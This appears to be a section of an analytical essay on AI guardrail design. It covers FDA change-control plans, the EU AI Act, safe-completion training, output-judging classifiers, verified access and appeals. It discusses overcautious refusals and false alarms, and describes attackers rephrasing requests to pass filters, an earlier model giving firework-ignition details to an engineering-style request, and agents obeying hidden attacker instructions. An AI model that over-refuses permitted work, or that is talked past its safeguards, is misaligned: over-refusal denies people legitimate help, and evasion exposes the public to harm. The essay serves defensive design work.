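The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed model. A manufacturer often needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, it can skip that review if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorized. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version, August 2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The right-hand column shows what an AI company might write for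 a guardrail.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Possible version for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retrain the biology classifier to allow questions about lab results |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining and testing, with pass marks set in advance | Release the update only if misses are at most one percentage point above the launch version's |
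| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, and of all the changes together | Report the combined effect of all updates since launch on each kind of harm |

In one FDA example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster, provided that the share of real lesions it flags (sensitivity) and the share of harmless tissue it does not flag (specificity) stay above set levels. A retrained version processes images 20% faster and performs as well as the original, so the manufacturer can release it without another review. The plan does not cover using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, so that requires a new submission, and changing the plan generally does too.

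A plan like this covers both kinds of error, unlike the figure Anthropic published for its August biology update.

The law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing one. The comparison must use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

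Few manufacturers use these plans, which are optional. Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not say what was discouraging manufacturers.

An ordinary chatbot is outside this system unless its maker seeks authorization for it as a medical device. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, but that guidance would not cover ordinary chatbots either.

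### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to disregard or override their output, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. A programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them is relying on it too much. But the power to override a system offers little protection if the person overseeing it is too tired to use that power well.

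Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. A guardrail that automatically retrained on complaints about its own blocks could create such a loop. If employees instead read the complaints and raise the threshold by hand, the article might not apply, because the system itself is not learning.

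Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring and some safety parts of regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it has a guardrail, but a hiring tool built on the same model might be. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. There is therefore little experience of how either article works in practice.

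### Judging the answer instead of the request

A provider can avoid some false alarms by judging whether the answer would be dangerous instead of whether the request looks suspicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this in GPT-5 with a method called safe completions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the details but pointed to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

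During training, each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a fully helpful but seriously unsafe answer gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a safe refusal that offers some useful alternatives might get 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Under a weighted sum, with 70% for helpfulness and 30% for safety, the unsafe answer would win by 0.70 to 0.58. Multiplying the scores prevents a model from making up for a severe violation by pleasing the user. But a fully helpful answer with a mild violation, scored 0.6 for safety, still gets 0.6, more than the safe refusal.

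To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and did about as well as the refusal-trained version on openly malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared the two versions on requests related to wrongdoing, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on both measures, though those two models differ in much more than safety training.

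In one category, openly malicious requests about illicit wrongdoing, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates mild violations. Their finding that unsafe answers were less severe on average is weak support, because adding minor failures would lower the average even if the serious ones remained. The human ratings are more reassuring, since the share of all answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third.

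Part of the gain in helpfulness came from OpenAI deliberately loosening its rule, though the model may also have become better at applying it. OpenAI used to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Someone could still assemble a dangerous project from answers that each look harmless.

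Separate guardrails can also judge the answer. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a guardrail for models that handle both images and text. It uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the coming answer will be harmful, so it can let through a dangerous request that the model is about to refuse. With one base model, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful cases and wrongly blocked 7.5% of harmless ones, while an older guardrail missed 6.3% and wrongly blocked 71%.

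Much of this improvement seems to come from training on labels based on whether the answer was harmful. When Li and Zhan retrained another older guardrail on such labels, the chance that it scored a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 62% to 95%, close to OutGuard's 97%. But OutGuard still blocked 58% to 63% of harmless questions that look harmful, so it would not end the complaints.

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model respond first and steps in only if the response conflicts with a separate judgment of the request. Across nine tests on three small models, correct refusals rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. False refusals also rose, by 3 to 10 points, on XSTest, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. Calculated for that benchmark, discrimination (d′) rose by 0.2 to 0.5 and the threshold (c) fell by 0.4 to 0.8, so the system became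 somewhat more accurate and considerably stricter.

This is partly because a bad answer is easier to correct than a mistaken refusal. The system can always replace a bad answer with a standard refusal, but to undo a mistaken refusal, it has to prompt the model again, and the model may refuse again.

### Access for verified professionals

It is impossible to tell from a request alone whether the person who sent it is honest. Scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, as Anthropic points out, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program therefore gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company has a similar program for cybersecurity.

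Verification works by changing the base rate. In the worked example, 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold is 2.15. If only 1 in 10,000 requests from verified users is harmful, the best threshold for them is about 3.3.

| Users | Best threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Misses per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
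| Everyone | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 560 |
| Verified professionals | 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% | 90 |

The classifier would hardly ever interrupt honest professionals, and misses per million requests would fall because so few requests are harmful. But it would stop only one harmful request in ten, so almost all the protection would come from the identity check. Most harmful requests from a stolen account would get through. The threshold should also be lower than 3.3 if a trained professional could do more damage with the same answer.

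The checks burden honest users. The engineer who wrote the ./techtipsy post would have faced the delay and the identity check, and would also have had to give up any exemption from data retention, which worried him because of his company's intellectual property. Anthropic could still have turned him down. A student or hobbyist may find it even harder to show a professional need. If the checks deter many honest people, the strict general guardrail will keep blocking them, and they will keep complaining.

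### Clearer refusals, appeals and fewer questions

A clear reason for a refusal can help an honest user rephrase the request or find another source. It may also make the refusal less annoying, though in Nahar and colleagues' experiment explanations helped less when refusals were more frequent. Attackers can use the same explanation to find wording that passes. A provider could reduce this risk by naming the topic that caused the block but not the exact feature the classifier detected.

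An appeal lets a provider correct one mistaken block without moving the threshold for everyone. In the worked example, a threshold of 2 produces 22,700 false alarms a day. If users appeal 1% of them, reviewers receive about 227 appeals from honest users. If attackers appeal 10% of the 500 harmful requests the guardrail catches, they add 50 more. About 18% of appeals would then concern harmful requests, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. Reviewers who approved appeals by default would let those harmful requests through. Retraining the classifier only on successful appeals would give it examples of false alarms but not of misses.

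For agents, the simplest way to reduce complaints is to ask fewer questions. Bengio and colleagues recommend matching human approval to an action's risk and how easily someone could reverse it. They describe how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. They also cite Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may create approval fatigue, which is another reason to limit how many prompts an agent can produce.

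The same report recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This could lead to threshold erosion if the only evidence of reliability is that nobody has reported a problem. An agent that is reliable on ordinary work may still obey an attacker's hidden instructions. A company that relaxes approvals should first test the agent on the dangerous cases the approvals were meant to catch.

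### The harm that strict guardrails do

A strict guardrail does harm when it holds up medical research or stops someone from fixing a security flaw. It may also push people toward tools with weaker guardrails or none, where nobody can see what they are doing.

The evidence for this second effect is thin. The engineer behind ./techtipsy switched models after Claude's safeguards stopped him, but that is a single case. Many Claude Code sessions start with all permission prompts turned off, which is broader evidence. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. But some people would turn off the prompts however accurate they were, and Anthropic published the Claude Code and Gusto examples to promote auto mode.

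A provider could learn more by loosening a guardrail for a random group of users and comparing their cancellation rate with that of other users. It still could not see what the users who canceled did elsewhere.

Displacement matters most when other models can do the same harm. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards people can remove, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 causes about 400 false alarms for each extra harmful request it stops. If nine in ten of the people it stops can get equally good help elsewhere, the figure rises to about 4,000 for each harmful request it actually prevents. For help that only the newest models can give, the figure stays near 400 until the open models catch up.
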